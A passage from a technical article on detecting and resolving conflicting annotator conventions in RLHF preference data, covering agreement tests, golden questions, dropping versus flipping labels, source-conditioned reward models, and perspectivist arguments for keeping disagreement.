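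Testing individual annotators for carelessness can take even more pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three public datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected pairs per annotator, because most of the comparisons are close calls. Testing a source or a group of annotators is more practical for most developers.

### Diluted averages and false alarms

A whole-subset average can also hide a small conflict region. If relabelers agree with 20% of a vendor's labels on refusals and 80% of the rest, and refusals make up 6% of the pairs, overall agreement is 76.4%. It would fall below 50% only if refusals made up more than half of the subset. Detecting the difference between 76.4% and an 80% control would take about 2,100 pairs from each source. Fifty refusal pairs would show the reversal clearly, but a random sample of 100 pairs would contain only about six, so the developer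 should sample the suspected region separately.

Testing many small subsets causes false alarms. If the developer compares 40 combinations of vendor and topic with the control at the 5% level, and all of them follow the target standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.125%. Guessing would produce 35 or fewer agreements out of 100 about 0.18% of the time, so a subset with 35 agreements would narrowly miss the corrected threshold. The developer can instead relabel a second random sample from the lowest-scoring subset and test only that sample.

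### Why annotators disagree

Low agreement with the target standard doesn't show what the annotators were doing instead. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets that include each annotator's labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and marked a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The paper treats a one-point difference between an annotator's ratings of the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. It also restores the high-disagreement pairs omitted from HelpSteer2's public release.

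A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless no annotator had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check their agreement, which was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

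| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
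| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. But their categories describe the prompts and responses, so they can't show whether a preference for short answers came from taste or from a guideline. The direction of the choices is a better indication. Suppose a developer finds 40 pairs on which a vendor's labels differ from the anchor labels because of length. If the vendor chose the shorter response in 36 of them, its annotators probably shared a rule, whereas 21 would make individual taste more plausible.

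A reward model's confidence won't identify pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the average HelpSteer2 ratings, then measured the gap between its scores for the two responses. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called a tie. An AI judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided annotators (74%) as on pairs where they agreed (73%). When annotators were divided between a refusal and a compliant reply, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Relabeling the anchor set with such a judge would therefore introduce the judge's own convention on refusals.

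The researchers did better with reward models that predict a distribution of scores. Their version of the mean-and-variance model learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It counts a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. If response A leads by 1 on average and the standard deviation of the difference is 1, the model predicts that 0.6% of annotators will significantly prefer B, compared with 11% if the standard deviation is 2.

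On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 at identifying pairs with strong disagreement, compared with 0.458 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. Random guessing would score 0.5. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the distribution of ratings scored 0.648, about 0.16 above the standard models. The mean-and-variance model matched the standard model's accuracy at predicting preferences. A score near 0.65 is good enough for choosing which pairs to relabel first, but too low to confirm a conflict.

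### Whether the labels are stable

If the original annotators are still available, the developer can ask them to relabel some pairs, since annotators who follow a consistent standard should choose the same labels again.

| Agreement with the anchor set | Agreement with own earlier labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | The target standard |
| 35% | 90% | A different standard, applied consistently |
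| 50% | 52% | Guessing |
| 50% | 90% | Two opposite standards, or a rule unrelated to the target, such as always choosing the longer answer |

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect a settled view. They found that when the same person rated near-identical material more than once in PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

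In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the rate was 36% across seven pairs of prompts, but in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs whose prompts had equivalent meanings, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

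These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves reward models. Filtering could also favor one convention over another, since a strict annotator who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent.

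Consistency checks can't detect annotators who interpret a criterion differently but apply their interpretation consistently. If one person always reads "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, both will pass the checks. High consistency in a suspect subset can therefore help rule out guessing, but only the comparison with the anchor set shows that the annotators' rule differs from the target.

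### Golden questions

Golden questions are pairs with a known answer that a developer mixes into an annotator's normal work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using a few tens to a hundred, with clear answers and the same format as the other pairs. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and suggest that experts then filter the list. On most of their six datasets, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

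In an experiment with 90 online annotators, Liu and colleagues compared these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they measured the gap in labeling accuracy on the remaining pairs between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one. The gap was larger for the golden questions, so they were better at identifying careful annotators.

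A careful annotator who follows a different rule can fail a golden question about a refusal, especially if a reward model with its own convention selected the question. The developer should therefore choose golden questions from outside the suspected conflict region and use anchor pairs inside it. Someone who guesses has only a 0.13% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 golden questions right. If an annotator reaches that score but matches only 3 of 20 anchor labels on refusals, inattention is a poor explanation.

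### Asking annotators to judge the reasons

An annotator's explanation can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, particularly if the annotator still accepts it weeks later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a sentence to explain each label. Earlier annotators had disagreed on nearly all of these items. At least a month later, the four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

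A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation. For example, one text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to decide whether they could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the text contradicted this, but later rejected their explanation because the text gives no maximum. The label counted as an error even though two colleagues had accepted the explanation.

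Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the explanations they rejected raised label agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. But a majority could also reject a legitimate minority convention, so an annotator's own verdict is safer for identifying mistakes. After annotators removed their own errors, items still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average.

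Automatic methods were less successful at finding the errors. Random ordering scored 14.7% on average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the real errors first. Methods based on how a model learns each label scored 18–23%, GPT-4 scored 31%, and counting colleagues' approvals scored 47%. GPT-4 is now old, so a current model may do better.

The procedure has to change slightly for preference data, because an annotator's reason can be sincere but contrary to the target standard. The developer can ask annotators whether they still accept the reason, and ask the trained relabelers whether the standard allows it. For example, annotators might still accept "The shorter answer is enough" while the relabelers say the standard doesn't allow it. If this keeps happening with the same reason, that reason is probably the rival rule in the annotators' own words.

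Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test for such judgments. It models the chance that judge k accepts annotator i's explanation of item j:

log odds of acceptance = constant + annotator_i + judge_k + item_j + match_ik

The model estimates how much each term varies. Large variation between items means some items confuse everyone. Large variation in the match term means certain people consistently accept each other's reasons, as followers of a shared convention would. Estimating the match term's variation reliably would take many more than four annotators.

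Chew and colleagues also used the VariErr data to study how often people reject their own explanations. The rate varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items, so some people are more willing to admit mistakes than others. It is therefore better to compare each annotator's rate on the suspect subset with their own rate elsewhere. If someone rejects 10% of their explanations about recipes and 10% of those about refusals, they stand by their refusal labels as firmly as their recipe labels. If those refusal labels also contradict the anchor set, they are unlikely to be mistakes.

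## Removing, relabeling or separating the conflicting labels

Once developers have confirmed a conflict and chosen a target standard, they can drop the labels that depart from it, flip them by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, replace them with new human judgments, or keep them and give the reward model each label's source or objective as an extra input. The choice depends mainly on how many of the labels contradict the standard and how much trusted data covers the same topic.

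### What each treatment does to the labels

Suppose a trusted vendor and a suspect vendor each supplied 400 labels on refusals. By the target standard, 90% of the trusted vendor's labels are correct, but only 25% of the suspect vendor's are. New annotators following the written standard would get 95% right.

| Treatment of the suspect labels | Correct refusal labels in the pool | What it needs | What it loses |
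|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 of 800 (58%) | Nothing | A clear signal about refusals |
| Drop | 360 of 400 (90%) | A source, topic or annotator that defines the subset | All 400 pairs, including 100 correct labels |
| Flip | 660 of 800 (83%) | Evidence that well over half of the labels are wrong | The 100 correct labels, which become wrong |
| Relabel by hand | 740 of 800 (93%) | Trained annotators and a written standard | Time and money |
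| Give the source as an input | 400 labels under each tag | Tags, and similar prompts under both | Little, if the prompts overlap |

Dropping the conflicting labels leaves a cleaner set than flipping them, but only half as many labels. With 400 trusted labels on refusals, dropping is probably the better choice. If the trusted vendor had supplied only 20, dropping would leave the reward model with just those 20, while flipping would leave 420, of which 76% would be correct.

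The treatment should cover only the pairs where the labeling conventions conflict. If the suspect vendor supplied 10,000 pairs and follows a different rule on 600 of them, the other 9,400 can stay as they are.

A developer can also keep suspect labels but give them less weight in training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models that have to serve a particular target but learn from mixed sources. Weighting suits a source that is only noisy. If 75% of a subset's labels contradict the target, giving the subset any weight above zero still pushes the reward model away from the target on balance.

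### PrefCleanBench: removal usually beat flipping

Yeh and Li compared removing flagged pairs with flipping their labels in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods. Five of its detectors come in both versions. These detectors include GPT-4o as a judge, the reward gap averaged over several models, and votes by a committee of six outside reward models. The other three methods only remove pairs, for example those with simple prompts.

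The researchers applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the chosen responses and trained it further with DPO. A separate reward model scored the Llama model's replies. For 200 test prompts, GPT-4o also compared the replies with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

Removal gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Measured against no cleaning at all, removal raised the average reward in 13 of 20 cases and flipping in only 3. The best method overall was to remove the pairs whose label a majority of the committee rejected:

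| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

To see why flipping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so flipping the label did not help. Flipping also made some correct labels wrong.

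The second problem can be large. In the earlier example, 90% of labels are correct, and a checking model that picks the right response 85% of the time rejects 22% of them. Removing the rejected labels leaves 1.9% of the remaining labels wrong. Flipping them instead leaves 15% wrong, which is worse than the original 10%. That 15% is the checking model's own error rate, because flipping every label it rejects turns the dataset into a copy of its preferences.

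Flipping may not be the only cause of the drop to 3.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When Yeh and Li removed only the pairs whose label all six models rejected, the average reward also fell, to 3.3, even though majority voting removes all of those pairs and more. They do not report how much the scores vary between training runs, and the benchmark has no control that removes pairs at random. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, about 4% of HH-RLHF, raised the average reward from 6.0 to 6.7, so some of the gain from removal could come from training on fewer pairs.

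PrefCleanBench uses a reward model for scoring, so it also has its own labeling convention. If that model shares a convention with the committee, removing labels that contradict the convention will raise the score whether or not the labels were mistakes. Scores from two other reward models also favored majority-vote removal on PKU-SafeRLHF, but one of those models is from the same series as a committee member. GPT-4o is prompted to consider level of detail, which would count against a target standard that prefers the shortest sufficient answer. Developers should therefore heed the benchmark's general warning about flipping labels but not rely on its ranking of methods.

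### When flipping works

Flipping has worked better in other studies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model learned more effectively after the researchers flipped the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used flipping on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checks by people, language models and reward models. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised their 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. They added only pairs whose reversed labels agreed with human preferences.

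The clearest case comes from Movva and colleagues, whose sparse autoencoder had found a feature for refusals, which LMArena voters strongly disliked. They ranked the LMArena pairs by this feature, flipped the labels of up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Without flipping, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it consistently favored unsafe replies. With 1,000 labels flipped, it got 46.2%. Accuracy on the other categories stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

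The main difference from PrefCleanBench is that the researchers knew more about the labels they flipped. They had a named feature and had read the pairs with the highest values, so they knew that most of the labels were wrong by a standard that favors safety, and that the rejected responses, mostly justified refusals, were good. When a committee votes against a label, the label may still be right, or both responses may be bad.

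Both conditions matter for HH-RLHF, where many harmlessness pairs contain no good reply. Flipping the label on such a pair would only train the reward model to score the other bad reply higher, so dropping the pair is safer.

A developer can also use a named feature to set the label directly instead of flipping it. Suppose voters chose the unsafe reply in 900 of the 1,000 pairs and the refusal in the other 100. Flipping all the labels would make 900 correct and 100 wrong. Marking the refusal as better in every pair would make all 1,000 correct. Someone has to check at least a random sample of these pairs to confirm that the target standard calls for a refusal.

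The safety accuracy in the LMArena result is still low at 46.2%, since several reward models in Liu and colleagues' comparison score above 95%. The result also does not rule out that the reward model had started to favor unnecessary refusals, because such a model could still score well on the other RewardBench 2 categories, which cover skills such as factuality, math and following precise instructions. The two experiments also measure different things, since Movva and colleagues tested a reward model's choices and Yeh and Li scored the replies of trained language models.

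### Relabeling by hand

Relabeling handles the cases in which neither response deserves to win, because annotators can mark the pair for removal. It also works when only half of the labels are wrong and flipping would achieve nothing. The quality of the new labels depends heavily on what the annotators receive. Liu and colleagues had the same people relabel three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions and measured the effect on a reward model that started at 71.0 points:

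| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before relabeling differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from relabeling by annotators who saw only the two responses could be due to chance. Those annotators have to decide for themselves what "better" means, which may introduce another convention. Annotators should follow the same written rulings as the people who labeled the anchor set.

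A developer can relabel only the pairs whose labels are most doubtful. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on labels from GPT-4o. They rank the pairs by reward gap and collect human labels for pairs near the bottom, where the reward model's scores least support GPT-4o's labels. They then retrain and repeat. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised test accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs achieved about a sixteenth of that gain.

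The saving may be smaller in practice, because the experiment collected no new human labels. Its "human" labels were HH-RLHF's own, after a reward model had reversed a quarter of them, and another reward model can probably predict such labels more easily than fresh human judgments. The ranking also favors pairs whose labels the current reward model rates as likely wrong, and a model that has learned the rival convention will not flag labels that follow it. Sampling from the conflict region itself is a better way to correct a known conflict.

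Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many of the doubtful pairs that nobody had checked, and both steps apply directly here. Without them, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% when they used both, because the corrected labels were too few to outweigh the remaining errors. Similarly, if 75% of 1,000 refusal labels are wrong and a developer relabels 100 of them perfectly, about 68% of the full set is still wrong. Dropping the other 900 would leave 100 correct labels, which the developer can give extra weight. Too much weight causes overfitting, and in their experiments repeating labels eight times worked less well than four.

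### Giving the reward model the objective as an input

The fourth treatment gives the reward model a source tag c along with the prompt x and response y, so developers don't have to decide which individual labels to correct. The score r(x, y, c) can then follow one rule for "vendor 1" and another for "vendor 2". The model still learns from both sources where they agree, such as on the difference between a working recipe and a broken one. When developers later use the reward model to guide a language model, they always supply the tag of the source that follows the target standard.

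The tag can be a number or a piece of text. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes giving a single reward model a different system prompt for each kind of preference data, to reconcile conflicts between domains. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the reward model the rule itself in words, with the aim that the model can also apply rules it has not seen in training.

Conditioning works only if the labels for each objective cover the same kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested what happens when they do not, using the version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added AI labels under the opposite objective. That version includes red-team conversations judged for helpfulness and ordinary requests judged for harmlessness, which the original dataset lacks.

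From this they built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, each with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The sets differed in how often the type of prompt matched the objective, from 50% (no relationship) to 100% (as in the original HH-RLHF). On each set, they trained three kinds of reward model on top of a frozen language model:

- One network that receives the objective as an extra input.
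- A shared network with a separate output head for each objective.
- The two-headed model with an adversary, a further network that tries to guess the objective from the shared network's output. Training rewards the shared network for making that guess difficult, which discourages it from relying on the type of prompt.

The researchers tested on new pairs, for which guessing gives 50% accuracy. They reported accuracy separately for pairs whose prompt type matched the objective and pairs whose prompt type did not.

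| Training pairs with matching prompt type | Mismatched test pairs: extra input | Mismatched: two heads | Mismatched: two heads and adversary | Matched: two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

When prompt type and objective always matched in training, all three models did little better than chance on mismatched pairs, although their accuracy on matched pairs looked good. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have missed the problem.

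The failure occurs because each tag always appears with the same type of prompt. Suppose all the lock-picking prompts have the harmlessness tag and all the recipe prompts have the helpfulness tag. One reward model could learn to prefer refusals under the harmlessness tag, and another could learn to prefer refusals on lock-picking prompts whatever the tag. Both fit every training label equally well, but they disagree about a lock-picking prompt with the helpfulness tag. The data contain no such example, so neither more pairs of the same kind nor a different architecture can determine which is right. Anonymous labels raise similar identification problems, but writing the tags in words doesn't necessarily solve this one. A detailed system prompt is no better than a numeric tag if it always appears with the same kind of request.

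With some overlap, the architecture did matter. In the 90% condition, 3,000 of the 30,000 training pairs were mismatched, and the model with the adversary scored 5.4 points higher on mismatched test pairs than in the 100% condition, about half the improvement from full randomization. The model with the extra input gained only 1.0 point. These exact figures may not carry over to human annotators, because the added labels came from GPT-3.5, which often disagreed with people.

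A developer with two vendors can create the overlap by sending some of each vendor's prompts to the other, starting with the pairs that both groups labeled to confirm the conflict. If the vendor that follows the target standard has never labeled a topic and no longer can, a tag won't provide the missing labels, and the developer should relabel some of the other vendor's pairs on that topic.

To test directly whether the tag has any effect, the developer can score held-out pairs twice, once with each tag. The preferred response should usually change with the tag in the conflict region and stay the same on recipes. If changing the tag makes no difference to lock-picking pairs, the reward model is probably relying on the prompt.

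### Checks after the treatment

Each check needs anchor pairs that the developer has not used for training or for choosing the treatment. Overall accuracy on these pairs is the first number to calculate, but it can hide a bad trade. Suppose the conflict region makes up 6% of pairs, and the treatment raises accuracy there from 30% to 80% but lowers it elsewhere from 80% to 77%. Overall accuracy was

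0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 30% = 77.0%

and is now

0.94 × 77% + 0.06 × 80% = 77.2%

Treating the conflicting labels can improve a reward model's accuracy on the pairs where the conventions conflict but reduce it on the rest, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. The developer should therefore sample the conflicting pairs separately and report both accuracies. About 100 of these pairs are enough to show an improvement from 30% to 80%, but detecting a smaller loss on ordinary pairs takes a larger sample. If only one of the old and new models is correct on 10% of 1,000 ordinary pairs, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 3-point loss would be detectable.

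Accuracy within the conflict region also needs to be measured separately for pairs where the target standard calls for a refusal and pairs where it calls for an answer. After a developer has flipped hundreds of labels toward refusal, the reward model may favor refusing everyone, including the locked-out homeowner. It would then score close to 100% on the refusal pairs and close to 0% on the answer pairs. A test set with only refusal pairs would make the relabeling look completely successful.

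The third check is coverage, which matters most after removal. The developer counts the remaining pairs by topic, language and type of request. A vendor that supplied 10% of the pool may have supplied 80% of the medical questions, and dropping its labels could leave too few to learn from. Average scores are a poor guide to coverage, as the PrefCleanBench result with 4% of HH-RLHF suggests. Xu and colleagues found that strict filtering helped most in the early rounds, when many labels were wrong, but that the greater variety of a less filtered dataset became more valuable later.

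To separate the effect of removing a convention from that of having less data, the developer can train a control model after dropping the same number of randomly chosen pairs from the same topics. The developer should train both versions several times with different random seeds. If accuracy in the conflict region rises by 20 points after removing the convention's labels and by 2 after removing random pairs, the convention's labels were causing most of the problem. If accuracy on a topic falls by the same amount in both versions, the developer needs more labels on that topic under the target standard.

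## Whether the disagreement should be kept

Removing or changing labels that contradict the target standard makes sense only if the developer has good reason to prefer that standard. If relabelers agree with only 35% of a vendor's refusal labels, the vendor probably followed a different rule, but it may not have been a worse one. Perspectivism is the view that differing annotations can each be valid and that a dataset should not reduce them to one ground truth. It gives developers a reason to keep some rival conventions, but it is hard to reconcile with a product that has to follow one rule.

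### The perspectivist case

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that interpretation tasks often have no single correct answer. They asked people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. For a sentence about patients who developed a disease after receiving gadolinium agents, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings seemed reasonable. Annotators also split over a sentence that only implied that antibiotics treat typhus, but they agreed completely on one that stated it. The amount of disagreement therefore indicated how clear each sentence was, and keeping only the majority label would have discarded that information.

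They also warned that detailed guidelines can produce agreement without producing better labels. One guideline told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital counts as evidence that she is in the capital. Similarly, if trained relabelers agree on 95% of the pairs in an anchor set, the written standard is easy to apply but may still be a poor one.

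Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, ask whom a majority label represents. In one emotion recognition study, raters matched the majority less than half the time on average. In another study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority on more than 89%. The radiology result is weaker evidence for perspectivism, because an image can have one correct diagnosis. If each radiologist independently got 85% of the diagnoses right, the majority would nearly always be right and each radiologist would match it about 85% of the time.

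Collecting more labels per pair and then taking a majority vote makes a minority view harder to see. Suppose 30% of annotators consistently hold a minority view on a topic. With five randomly chosen annotators per pair, the majority label reflects that view on 16% of pairs. With 15 annotators per pair, the share falls to 5%.

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two versions of their position. Weak perspectivism collects many labels per item but may still combine them into one. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and evaluation. An extended version of the paper, first posted in 2021, uses the term "data perspectivism" for the general approach.

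Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Plank does not count slips of attention as variation, and accepts that some questions, such as whether an image contains a bird, have a single correct label. Plank advises releasing individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, take a similar view and call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

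### Objections and replies

A product usually needs one rule that its developer can enforce. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) gives the example of a social media company, which has to moderate posts under its own policy regardless of its annotators' personal views. Weak perspectivism is compatible with this because it allows a single final label. Any remaining objection would be to how the developer picked the rule. A pool in which one vendor supplied most of the labels has a majority convention that nobody chose. People can at least read a written rule and object to it, as Röttger et al. point out, but the process of writing it can leave out the people it affects most.

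Some labels also break a safety rule that should hold no matter how many people vote against it, and perspectivists need not defend them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and allows extra restrictions for safety. The question then is who sets those restrictions. Few people would object to excluding labels that favor bomb-making instructions. But a developer who excludes every label that favors explaining how to pick a lock has taken a side in a dispute between reasonable people, and calling those labels "unsafe" doesn't settle the dispute.

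Another objection is that many apparent preferences are unstable, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when people rated near-identical material differently. Preserving such labels would treat random variation as a point of view. Repeat labels partly answer this objection, since the developer can preserve only the differences that persist. However, Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that separating subjectivity from error is still an open problem. Aroyo and Welty, much like Tian and Zhu, avoid classing dissenting workers as careless if they agree with some other workers, so a view that only one person holds would still look like careless work.

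Another objection is cost. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers to a sentence stabilized at about 15 workers. Collecting 15 labels for every pair in a pool of 100,000 preference pairs would take 1.5 million labels, but a conflict region of 600 pairs would need only 9,000. A developer can therefore afford to record the range of views where the conventions conflict.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

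Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide in advance what they want from annotators. Prescriptive annotation discourages personal judgment and asks annotators to apply one rule, written in the guidelines. A dissenting label is then a problem, because either the annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Descriptive annotation asks for annotators' own views, as a survey would, so a dissenting label may be what the researcher wanted to find.

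In their experiment, 60 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 20 with different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
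| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was about 67% in the descriptive group. Detailed guidelines made people more consistent. The bottom row matters most for detecting conventions, because people who received the formal question and a short definition disagreed among themselves about as much as those giving personal opinions. The posts that divided each group didn't differ systematically either. A developer may therefore think that a vendor is applying a rule when its annotators are mostly reporting their own views.

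Pooling the two kinds of label creates a hidden conflict even if every annotator labels well. Suppose a vendor supplies 200 labels on refusals under a rule that requires refusing, and 5% of them are mistakes. A public voting site supplies 200 more on similar pairs, and its users prefer the refusal 60% of the time.

| Source | Labels for refusing | Labels for complying |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor with a rule | 190 | 10 |
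| Public votes | 120 | 80 |
| Pool | 310 (77.5%) | 90 (22.5%) |

The pooled figure of 77.5% measures neither how well the vendor followed the rule nor what the public prefers. Of the 90 labels that favor complying, 80 are honest answers to the question that voters received and ten are mistakes. A label-error detector that removed all 90 would discard the honest answers, but keeping all 90 as a minority view would count the mistakes as opinions. Röttger and colleagues describe datasets that leave disagreement unmanaged as "an undesirable middle ground".

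### Three forms of pluralism

A developer who preserves differing views still has to choose what the finished model does with them. Sorensen and colleagues define three options. Suppose a user asks whether adult children should support their parents financially.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, perhaps in a single reply that covers duty, affordability and the role of the state. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a society considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a religious tradition. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If 60% of that population says yes, about 60% of the model's replies are yes.

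| Form | Data it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A set of candidate answers for each question, with judgments of whether each is reasonable | A badly drawn range gives false balance to weak answers |
| Steerable | Labels linked to a perspective, on prompts that several perspectives share | Somebody has to choose the perspectives, and broad ones become stereotypes |
| Distributional | Individual answers from a representative sample of a defined population | Common but harmful opinions appear often |

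Ordinary preference pairs are a poor fit for all three forms. The label on a pair shows which reply won, but the losing reply may also have been acceptable. A steerable model needs tags, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed experimentally that tags work only if the prompts overlap. For the distributional form, about 100 people would have to answer each question to estimate an even split to within 10 percentage points. Few preference datasets have that many labels per pair, and a vendor's annotators are not a random sample of any population.

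The three forms also suit different products. Sorensen and colleagues warn that random variation is undesirable when a model's behavior must be tightly controlled, which would rule out the distributional form for safety rules. They also present evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism. The Overton form may need less change because, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), longer replies typically include a few perspectives already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to include multiple perspectives in its replies, without extra models for different communities.

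### Rating acceptability instead of picking a winner

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data that the Overton form needs. Twenty Malaysian participants judged replies to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Each prompt went to three of them, who marked each of its three replies as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, formed in 1963, so a person's region and history can affect which answer seems right.

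On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies each had the support of a majority of the three raters. A method that keeps only the top reply would discard the others. The loss would be uneven across reply positions, because one position won on 57 prompts and another on only 14, even though every position had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts.

The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted each reply at random with that probability, 72% of replies would have had majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such replies. With ties broken alphabetically, the three positions would have won about 56, 31 and 19 times, close to the actual 57, 36 and 14. These numbers therefore fit random acceptance as well as they fit shared cultural perspectives, and the written reasons are better evidence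 of shared perspectives. The study does show that a forced choice can hide how many replies people would accept, but it doesn't estimate what Malaysians in general prefer, and the researchers did not train a reward model.

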